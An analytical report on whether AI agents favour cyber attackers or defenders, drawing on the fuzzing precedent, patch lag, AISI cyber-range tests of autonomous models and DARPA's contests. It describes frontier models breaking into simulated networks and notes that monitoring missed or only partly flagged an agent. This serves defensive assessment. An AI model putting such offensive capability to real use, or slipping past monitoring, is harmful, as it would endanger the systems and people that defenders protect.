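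Saying that the result depends on the defender is useful only if we know which conditions matter. Garfinkel and Dafoe look at how much attackers and defenders invest. Later work also considers whether defenders act on the vulnerabilities they find.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between attack and defence, measured by what each side must spend, can change as both sides spend more. An attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence may need more or less than $6 million to overcome $2 million. One example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France would plausibly have done better in 1940.

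Their model of software works in a similar way. *N* is the number of flaws in a system, and *A* and *D* are the numbers that the attackers' and the defenders' efforts would uncover. The number of zero-days that the attackers can expect to hold is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed.

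Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. The attackers find 100*p* flaws, and the defenders have missed a share 1 − *p* of those, which leaves 100*p*(1 − *p*) that attackers can use. That is 9 flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds half, and about 1 if each finds 99%. Equal progress on both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw, and helps defenders later, because they have missed almost nothing.

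Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain first, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the end. If the model is right, they may be describing two parts of one curve. But we can't tell from the model which part we are on, or how long the rising part will last.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, that nobody adds new flaws, and that finds rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The last is generous, since the final few flaws are usually the hardest to find. They report that the rise and fall still occurs if flaws get harder to find or if the two sides' finds overlap. New flaws are a bigger problem, since in their view defenders gain a decisive long-run advantage only if they can find a large majority of the flaws, and do so faster than developers add more.

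The number of flaws left to attackers depends heavily on how much the two sides' findings overlap. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and the defenders' 50 include 80% of the attackers', the attackers are left with 10 instead of 25. If both sides find the same flaws, the attackers are left with none. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might overlap more than human researchers do, which would help defenders even in the short run. Guo and colleagues expect the opposite from agents whose output varies from run to run.

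### Finding a flaw does not close it

The formula counts zero-days, so a flaw drops out of the total as soon as defenders know about it, even if nobody has installed a fix.

Suppose only 30% of the defenders' finds are fixed on every machine. Attackers then have 100*p*(1 − 0.3*p) flaws that still work somewhere. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, that is about 70 instead of 1. As long as defenders fix half or fewer of their finds everywhere, attackers gain usable flaws whenever both sides get equally better at searching. Overlap between the two sides' finds hardly helps either. In the example where defenders know 80% of what the attackers know, the attackers keep 38 flaws instead of 10.

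"Everywhere" is a strict test, because a flaw that owners have fixed on 99% of machines still counts as open. That is reasonable if the attacker will take any victim, but too pessimistic if the attacker wants one well-run bank.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general theory, the defence may never catch up in some cases. They doubt, for example, that a warship could ever fire enough missiles to block every path an incoming missile might take, so they expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. Software that nobody patches may end up in the same position, even if defenders find every flaw.

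### Organisations that lag behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides organisations into a leading edge and a trailing edge. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, spend heavily on security and can change their systems quickly. Trailing-edge organisations run old software, understaff their security teams and install patches late. The paper puts far more companies near the trailing edge. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

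The credit agency Equifax is the paper's main example. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which circulated the warning to its staff and patched its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax noticed at the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching tools and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not followed the advice.

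Equifax already knew about this flaw, so a better search for flaws would not have helped. AI might instead have helped by working out from logs and network traffic which machines still ran the outdated version. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that such tools will be harder to adopt than tools that review code, because programming languages are much the same everywhere while each company's network is different.

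Laggards may not catch up quickly even after they see the danger. Equifax had been trying to modernise its security for two years when the attack came. If attacks rise across many industries at once, companies will compete for the same small pool of specialists. Companies also don't bear all the harm from a break-in, since much of it falls on the people whose data the attackers steal.

### Four defenders with the same agents

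The next table applies the illustration to four kinds of defender. All the figures are invented. In every row, each side independently finds 20% of 100 flaws before it has agents and 90% afterwards. The rows differ only in the share of flaws found by the defenders that end up fixed everywhere.

| Defender | Finds fixed everywhere | Usable flaws before agents | Usable flaws with agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
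| Browser maker | 95% | 16 | 13 |
| Volunteer project | 60% | 18 | 41 |
| Hospital running old software | 30% | 19 | 66 |
| Maker of devices that cannot be updated | 0% | 20 | 90 |

Before agents, the four defenders are almost equally exposed because nobody finds many vulnerabilities. Afterwards, the browser maker is slightly safer and the other three are worse off.

A browser maker can deliver fixes through automatic updates, but volunteer projects such as OpenBSD often have to rely on users to install them. These projects also have little money for security reviews, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that an attacker with a large budget for running models could come to know parts of the code better than its maintainers do.

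A hospital usually can't fix flaws in its software itself. It has to wait for the vendor's update, then install it without interrupting care. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day, although Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier.

Devices are in the worst position. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in the OpenSSL encryption software in 2014, had a simple fix, and users of affected web servers and browsers could upgrade quickly. Owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software, which took weeks, or never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business. A company that sells devices it can't update benefits from agents only before the sale, while it can still change the code.

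The table probably overstates how well the volunteers and the hospital would do, because it assumes that they, or someone acting for them, search as well as the attackers.

### Money, staff and permission to use the tools

Withers doubts that defenders will be able to afford to search as thoroughly as attackers. Most automated security tools have needed little computing power, but the strongest AI models cost more the longer they run. A defender has to search all the software it depends on, while an attacker can choose one part. A company that relied on 500 programs and paid as much to search each one as Anthropic paid to search OpenBSD would spend nearly $10 million, while an attacker who picked one program would spend $20,000. The makers of widely used programs can pay once for all their users, so the problem is worst for software that a company wrote for itself.

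Recent British experience suggests that defenders may run out of staff time before they run out of money. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations used AI models to scan their public code. The scans produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, and the organisations fixed all the critical ones. But the agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the usual repair process. The number of flaws the scans missed can't be worked out from the total, and a deeper search would have cost more.

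This fits the National Academies' argument that AI can speed up an attacker's work more easily than a defender's. An attacker can use AI to scout, search for flaws and deceive staff in fewer, faster steps. Defenders need several teams to check alerts, coordinate a response and install patches, and rushing can break something. The National Academies therefore expect attackers to gain in the near term, but think the balance could later shift towards defenders if investment and coordination continue. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Major break-ins eventually led to reporting rules, cyber insurance and safer ways of writing software. If AI follows the same course, much of the improvement will come after attacks have already done damage.

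The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the balance "critical but dynamic" and argues that it depends partly on who gets access to models, what research receives funding, and what standards apply to AI tools. Defenders find it hard to adopt these tools in sectors where a failure could be dangerous, because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality. A power company could have the money and staff for an agent and still be unable to use it. Attackers don't need anyone's assurance that a tool is reliable before they use it.

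### What simulated networks show

Defenders also differ in how they set up their systems. An attacker who has broken into one computer can often go further because an account has too many rights, a password is stored in a readable file, or a server runs outdated software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to test how well AI agents can move through a network this way. AISI says experts build these simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses leading from a first foothold to the attacker's goal. The ranges it used until mid-2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

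Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and finished 22 steps on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI estimated the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI concluded from the first test that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

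Stronger security settings alone are no longer enough to stop the best agents. AISI later built Zero Energy, a range with better security controls and no route deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, using routes the designers had not planted, while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

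Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. All 12 runs succeeded, whereas the $50 run in the OpenBSD search was a rare success. But the test conditions somewhat favoured the model, because an error in the setup gave it a head start, AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version, and no security team was watching. A company that watches its network might have had several hours to notice the intruder.

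### Agents that look for weak settings on the owner's behalf

AISI has also used agents to search its own systems, which gives more direct evidence about settings and permissions. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff spent two weeks searching a test copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. They tried three methods. A coding agent read the source code, an autonomous agent explored the running system with an ordinary researcher's access, and a security specialist worked with a model step by step, approving each action.

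Of the three methods, reading the code was the easiest to start and produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical". Many of these warnings were wrong. Some flagged deliberate trade-offs, and others flagged problems that a safeguard elsewhere already dealt with. Sorting the warnings took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this method became the most labour-intensive.

The other two methods found a real error in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could have combined five steps to reach other people's work and data. One model found the route for less than £150, and the whole project cost under £1,000 in model fees. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They fixed the error, which also made the real platform safer because it had the same settings.

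The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial system raised no security alert about the autonomous agent. A more advanced one flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. So two organisations with identical settings could face the same agent, and only the one with better monitoring would detect it.

The government scans also found configuration errors. One critical weakness, in an automated process attached to the code of an important digital service, could have let an outsider run commands on the government's own system. In another case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism, the kind of context that AISI's code-reading agent often missed. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that how teams organised the work mattered more than which strong model they used,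 and that the best findings still relied heavily on human experts.

These results are encouraging, but they come from organisations with specialists available. Neither exercise tested whether an agent could safely change live settings by itself, and a trailing-edge company has few people to check the agent's suggestions. An agent that removed every permission that looked unnecessary might lock a nurse out of a patient's records.

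Much of the official advice on settings doesn't require AI. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* tells organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, divide their networks into segments, disable unused accounts and services, and use multi-factor authentication. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate network segment even if the manufacturer no longer issues patches. Any flaw in the scanner remains, but an attacker who gets into the hospital's email has a harder time reaching the scanner.

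## What happened when fuzzing spread

Fuzzing is the main precedent for the optimistic view. Like AI agents, it made searching for flaws much easier for both sides, and Carlini and colleagues expect agents to follow the same course, with defenders gaining more in the end. The record partly supports this, since defenders did well where somebody paid for the computers and maintainers fixed the flaws that fuzzing found. But this took over two decades, and part of the defenders' advantage came from limits on what fuzzers can do that don't apply to agents.

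### Random characters and flipped bits

Ding and Le Goues's *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* traces the word "fuzz" to a study of UNIX that Barton Miller and colleagues published in 1990. The team fed random characters to the small standard programs that come with the operating system, and between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. The team was studying reliability, but such crashes often come from memory errors, which many attacks exploit.

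Microsoft later built a more deliberate tool called SAGE. It recorded the conditions a program checked while reading a file, then worked out which changes would send the program down a different path. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, who built SAGE, reported in 2012 that it had found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other tools had missed these bugs.

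Outsiders needed much less to find flaws. In March 2010 the security researcher Charlie Miller described a fuzzer that was five lines long. It changed one random bit of a PDF or PowerPoint file, opened the file to see whether the program crashed, and repeated this with another bit. Miller ran it for three weeks on each of Adobe Reader, Apple's Preview, Microsoft PowerPoint and OpenOffice. It found nearly a thousand unique ways to crash them, according to MacDailyNews' *Dumb fuzzer to discuss 20 security issues in Apple’s PDF renderer* (2010). WeLiveSecurity (2010) reported that Miller claimed to have found 20 exploitable flaws in Preview and three or four in each of the other programs.

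That is about 30 exploitable flaws among nearly a thousand crashes, and finding out which crashes mattered was slow. In slides from that July, Johnson (2010) and Charlie Miller put the number of distinct crashes in Preview alone at 220 to 280. A complicated crash could take a day to a week to diagnose, so these could have kept one specialist busy for a year or more. The slides also describe a researcher, Ben Nagy, whose fuzzer crashed Microsoft Word 200,000 times. Those crashes revealed only four exploitable flaws, and Nagy had to ask Microsoft for help sorting the crashes.

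Fuzzing gave software makers an advantage because they can fix a crash without knowing whether anyone could exploit it, while an attacker has to work out whether it is exploitable.

### Did fuzzers help attackers?

Carlini and colleagues recall fears that fuzzers would let attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and write that "they did." They cite no warning from the time and no particular attack.

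Some better evidence comes from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into popular products. Threatpost's *Respect The Fuzzer* reports that fuzzing found all the vulnerabilities used in the winning exploits. Criminals could run the same kind of tool, but we don't know how many did, because attackers seldom explain how they found a flaw.

Exploit prices suggest that fuzzing didn't make every kind of attack cheap. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* points out that brokers have been paying more for exploits even as search tools have improved, and that a chain of exploits for an iPhone can cost $9 million. If fuzzers had given attackers plenty of the flaws these exploits rely on, prices should have fallen. However, growing demand could also explain the rise, and AISLE is a security vendor with an interest in arguing that the best flaws remain hard to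 find.

### Google pays for the machines

AFL, a free fuzzer that Michal Zalewski released in 2013, made random testing much more directed. It records which parts of a program each input reaches. If an altered input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and alters it further, so its inputs gradually reach deeper into the program.

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs AFL and similar fuzzers on important open-source projects. Maintainers write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's data to their program. The service then removes duplicate crashes, reports each bug privately and checks whether the fix works. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that the service had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects after five months, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities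 and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

Some of these flaws were in programs that people already considered well tested. In *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor describes adding the two related image libraries to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. Researchers had already fuzzed and audited both, and one had said that no easy finds were left. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425.

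Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. Fuzzing found bugs in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The share first fell below 5% in the 26th session, then settled around a median of 2.19%. At that rate, a typical project that runs one session a day would find bugs in about eight sessions a year. Developers keep adding new bugs, so the continuing discoveries don't mean that the supply of old ones is inexhaustible. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs.

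The early burst is good news for projects that join, but it also means that many of them had bugs anyone with a fuzzer could have found before they joined.

Maintainers usually acted on the reports. Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs reported between 2016 and 2020. Of the bugs that developers fixed, half were fixed within 5.3 days and 90% within the 90 days that Google allows before it publishes a report. But 22% of all the bugs were still unfixed when they collected their data, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days. Google also publishes reports of unfixed bugs once the deadline passes, so attackers could read some of them.

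Many of the unfixed bugs were probably of little use to attackers. For about half of all the bugs, the main risk was that a program would crash or stall, and developers fixed the most dangerous type of memory error faster than average, in a median of 2.8 days. Still, only 98 of the 23,907 bugs had an entry in the CVE list that referred to the OSS-Fuzz report. Companies that rely on the list to decide which updates are urgent would have missed nearly all the rest.

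### Each new flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, help explain why a large defender can get ahead. They found that doubling the number of machines running the same fuzzer halves the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding a steadily growing number of new flaws in the same time takes an exponentially growing number of machines.

The reason is that some flaws are much rarer than others. If a random input has a probability *pᵢ* of triggering flaw *i*, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

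Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a fuzzer needs about a million inputs to find it. If each further flaw is half as likely to be triggered as the one before, the next takes about two million inputs and the one after that about four million. Doubling the number of machines then finds roughly one more flaw in the same time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one machine finds 10 flaws in a day and each doubling adds two more.

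| Machines | Flaws found in a day | Time to find the first 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 12 | 12 hours |
| 32 | 20 | 45 minutes |
| 1,024 | 30 | 84 seconds |
| 2,048 | 32 | 42 seconds |

A defender who runs 1,024 machines for a day and fixes all 30 flaws they find leaves little for an attacker with the same fuzzer, who would need 2,048 machines to find two more in a day. But if the defender used only one machine and fixed the 10 flaws it found, an attacker with 1,024 machines would find 20 that still work. Flaws that the defender found but didn't fix are the easiest to find, since the attacker's 1,024 machines can find those first 10 again in under two minutes.

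In a larger example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding new flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, finds even one at about 15% or less. This seems too low by their own rule, because five flaws from a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 flaws for each doubling. Even so, few attackers could afford 5 million machines.

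These examples go far beyond the data. Böhme and Falk tested almost 300 programs with two fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time. But they simulated extra machines by compressing the timings of ordinary runs, rather than running thousands of machines at once, and assumed that the machines could share their discoveries instantly. They counted vulnerabilities directly in 25 programs, each with a known flaw, and simulated at most 256 machines for that count.

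The rule also holds only if both sides use the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk quote Cornelius Aschermann, who objects that better methods can reduce the effort of finding a flaw "by orders of magnitude". An attacker with a better tool doesn't have to do the work the defender would need to find flaw number 31, because flaws that the old fuzzer rarely found may be easy for the new tool. Agents are a new tool, so a program that Google has fuzzed for years may still have flaws that an agent can find easily.

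### Fixed in Linux, open on phones

Google also fuzzes the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones. In November 2017 its automated service, syzbot, reported a memory error in the part of the kernel that lets Android apps communicate with each other. The report went to public mailing lists and included code that triggered the error. Developers fixed the error in February 2018, in Linux and in Android's own versions of the kernel.

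Neither the report nor the fix mentioned security. The fix never appeared in Android's monthly security bulletin, so many phones already on sale never received it, including Google's Pixel and Pixel 2.

Stone (2019), a member of Google's security research team Project Zero, describes rediscovering the flaw. In late summer 2019, Google received information that NSO Group, a company that sells spyware, had an Android exploit that helped install its Pegasus program. Google also received a list of affected phones and learned that the flaw had been fixed in newer versions of Linux without receiving a CVE number. Stone searched past kernel changes and found one that matched every detail.

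The flaw, now CVE-2019-2215, affected most Android devices made before September 2018. Google published it on 3 October 2019, after seven days instead of its usual 90, and had updates ready for its own phones by 7 October, 20 months after the original fix.

Stone had no copy of the exploit and inferred its use from marketing material and technical details. We also don't know whether the exploit's developers found the flaw themselves or learned of it from the fix or from syzbot's public report. If they used the report, a defender's fuzzing saved them from having to search for the flaw.

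Google Project Zero's *CVE-2019-2215* explains that the fix introduced a second memory error, which the fuzzer found in February 2018. Developers fixed that error the same month, but again the fix didn't reach phones already on sale.

Kernel developers have generally dealt with fuzzing reports more slowly than the projects in OSS-Fuzz. Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 bugs that syzbot found in four operating systems, in which Linux bugs took a median of 38 days to fix. They also cite a project that fuzzed kernels for business customers and found 132 bugs, of which only 41 were reproducible. Crashes that nobody can reproduce are hard to fix, and in OSS-Fuzz, 86% of the bugs that appeared only intermittently remained unfixed, compared with 12% of the others.

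Fixes pile up as well as reports. Stone describes picking out the Linux patches that affect security as "a huge undertaking", and suggests that Android could instead require phones to take all the kernel's stable updates regularly. This would have fixed CVE-2019-2215 even if nobody had noticed that it affected security.

### What fuzzers missed

Some flaws survive because fuzzers never reach the code that contains them. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops. GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The project had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. GitHub warns that joining OSS-Fuzz gives developers a false sense of security, and that some projects aren't being fuzzed at all because their code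 fails to build.

AI can help by writing more fuzz targets. Google has used language models for this since 2023. The Hacker News (2024) reports that an AI-written target exposed a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets couldn't have found it, although OpenSSL is among the most heavily fuzzed projects.

Fuzzers also miss some flaws in code that they run constantly. FFmpeg, the video library, divides each frame of a video into slices and numbers them, but it reserves one number to mean "no slice". In a frame with tens of thousands of slices, a real slice can receive the reserved number, and the program then writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it for 16 years, until Claude Mythos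 Preview found it.

OSS-Fuzz tested FFmpeg and found 17 potential vulnerabilities in it in the first five months. But real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that favours inputs that run new code probably wouldn't favour a frame with a thousand slices over one with ten, because both run the same code. Someone who reads the code can see the reserved number and ask what happens when the count reaches it. Carlini and colleagues don't consider this flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit, so it is better evidence of what agents can find than of how much damage they can do.

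Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in Linux's networking code that over four years of continuous fuzzing had missed. It appeared only when two tasks reached different parts of the code at almost the same moment. An agent identified the related functions and focused a fuzzer on them until the kernel crashed. The agent then worked out the cause in several hours, without human help.

The same team found a simpler mistake in the core of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment, the code should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the code checked for the opposite. This is easy to spot by reading the code, but to find it, a fuzzer would have had to send several messages of the right sizes and receive them in buffers of different sizes. The flaw was in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026.

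Fuzzers also rarely find logic errors such as a missing permission check, because these don't cause a crash. An agent can look for them by comparing the code with what the program is supposed to do.

### How far the comparison goes

Agents may be at the start of a burst of bug discoveries like the one OSS-Fuzz produced. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. They graded the results on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. The model produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and gained complete control of ten separate targets that were already fully patched. If maintainers fix these flaws first, the next ones may be much harder to find, as they were with fuzzers. But better models keep arriving, and each could start a new burst.

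The comparison between fuzzing and AI agents is weakest on the work that follows a crash. Ben Nagy needed Microsoft's help to sort the Word crashes. An agent can diagnose a crash and often write the exploit, so attackers lose much less time on crashes they can't exploit. Maintainers also save time on diagnosis, but they gain less, because they could already fix a crash without knowing whether it was exploitable.

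Agents are also more expensive to run and less reliable than fuzzers. Google's *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz has almost no false positives, whereas purely agentic scanners often have many. It adds that continuously scanning large codebases with the best models costs more than most projects can afford. For fuzzing, Google paid for the machines itself. If nobody funds agents on a similar scale, many open-source projects won't get the kind of search that made fuzzing so useful to defenders.

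Defenders were slow to make full use of fuzzing, even with Google paying. More than six years passed between Charlie Miller's talk and the launch of OSS-Fuzz. During that time, anyone could have run a five-line fuzzer on programs whose maintainers had never tried one.

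## Competitions in finding and fixing flaws

Who paid to run the tools heavily shaped the history of fuzzing. Contests give a cleaner comparison because every team gets the same programs, deadlines and budget. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for machines that find and fix flaws without human help. In the first, the machines also attacked each other.

### Mayhem and the Cyber Grand Challenge

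In a qualifying round in June 2015, teams had 24 hours to find and fix flaws in 131 programs, and together they found flaws in 99 of them. Seven finalists met in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For eleven hours, their machines examined unfamiliar programs in compiled form, wrote exploits against their rivals' copies and patched their own. A referee system checked every exploit and patch. Machines scored by proving flaws in their rivals' copies and by keeping their own secure without breaking them or slowing them down, so a clumsy patch could lower a machine's score even if it stopped every attack.

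Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It also became the first machine invited to the human hacking tournament at the DEF CON convention, as DARPA (2016) announced. Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams there.

In this contest, attackers faced defenders with similar tools, so it is unusually relevant to the balance between them. But the programs ran on a simplified system with few connections to the outside world, and each machine could apply its patches during the contest without waiting for anyone to install them.

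### What the AI Cyber Challenge rewarded

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 using real open-source software such as curl, the PDF library PDFBox and the network traffic analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted flaws in the code, most of them new but modelled on old ones, so that language models couldn't recall the answers from their training. Forty-two teams entered, and after a semifinal in August 2024, seven finalists received $2 million each (DARPA, 2024).

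Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Many of them competed on the winning team, and others organised the contest. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. In some challenges, the systems had to search a whole codebase, and in others a single change to the code. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives the time limits as 12 hours for a codebase and six for a change.

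Systems could earn points in four ways, with full points for immediate submissions and half for last-minute ones:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---:|
| An input that proves a flaw, for instance by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a static analyser's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the submissions that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

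A system that only proved a flaw got at most 2 points, while one that also patched it could get up to 8, plus any points for the bundle. The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 planted flaws, two fewer than the winner, but came sixth of seven because only three of its patches counted. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the lost patch points to a bug in how the team's system submitted patches.

Wrong answers also reduced a team's points on each challenge. If *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct, the reductions that Zhang and colleagues list (6% when *r* is 50%, 13% when it is 40%) fit a multiplier of

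1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

This penalty for wrong patches is lenient. The team Theori submitted 63 patches, of which only 20 were correct, and lost about 7% of its points. Without the penalty, it would have finished second, ahead of the security company Trail of Bits, as Trail of Bits (2025) suspected soon after the final. Theori still won $1.5 million for third place, whereas a volunteer maintainer who received the same 63 patches would have had to recognise and reject 43 of them. Many of the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so they may reflect a poor submission strategy more than poor repair skills.

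Nobody played the attacker in this contest. Systems could prove a flaw by causing a crash and did not have to use the flaw to break in. The final is therefore evidence of what defenders' systems could do in 2025, but not of whether attackers would have gained more from the same systems.

### Results of the final

The finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, teams had found 22 of 59 and patched 15, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, slides by the programme manager, Carney. The slides also show that the average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

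A rule change may explain part of the improvement. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its own system had proved that the flaw existed, which held back systems that were better at patching than at finding flaws. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against proofs from all the teams.

Kim and colleagues break the results down by team:

| Team | Planted flaws found | Correct patches | Spending | Score |
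|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | $75,400 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | $39,800 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million.

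As the table shows, the best-known figures from the contest are aggregate results. Carney's slides give them as 54 of 70 planted flaws found (77%) and 43 patched (61%). The best single system found 43 (61%) and correctly patched 31 (44%). An October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), mistakenly credits "one AI system" with the 77% and 61%, across 54 million lines of code, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the 77% for a single system. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised the aggregate figures to 86% and 68%.

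The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use such a system, because few maintainers would run seven of them. Still, the other six teams together added only 11 flaws to the 43 that Team Atlanta found. If the teams' finds had been independent, the seven together would have found about 69 of the 70 flaws. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug must have found at least 30 of the same flaws.

So much overlap helps defenders, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers have fewer usable flaws when both sides find the same ones. However, the contest probably exaggerated the overlap. The teams received the same fuzz targets, which led them to the same parts of each program, whereas an attacker could search elsewhere. Several systems also broke down partway through and so missed many of the same later challenges.

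### What a patch cost

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA called this "super, super cheap" compared with a person's time. But in Carney's slides, a success is a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so one flaw could count as several successes.

The $152 per success is also hard to reconcile with the total spending of $359,000, which would pay for about 2,400 successes at that rate. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. The $152 figure probably either includes duplicates or covers only the $82,000 that teams spent on language models, which would imply about 540 successes.

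The teams' total spending works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, but this includes the cost of seven teams searching for the same flaws. For a single team, the cost per correct patch is more useful. It was about $1,600 for Theori and $3,300 for Team Atlanta, including the cost of finding flaws. None of these figures includes the two years of work on the systems or the $250,000 in computing and model credits that each team received for development.

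### Fuzzers and language models together

According to Zhang and colleagues, most finalists combined two ways of searching for flaws. In the first, a fuzzer was the main tool and a language model supported it. Randomly changing inputs rarely produces a valid PDF, for example, so the model read the code to learn which format the program expected and wrote a small script to generate suitable starting inputs. Some teams also used the model when the fuzzer got stuck.

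In the second, the language model read the code, picked out suspicious places and tried to write an input that would trigger each flaw. Three teams split this task between one agent that tried to reach the suspicious code and another that tried to make it fail. Five teams passed the model's failed inputs to their fuzzers, since a small random change might make one of them trigger the flaw. Three also told the model which code the fuzzer had reached.

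To estimate how much the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws after the contest. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, which often needed inputs with a more complicated structure. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, and 15 of these were in challenges about a single code change. These challenges identified the changed lines, so the models had much less code to analyse.

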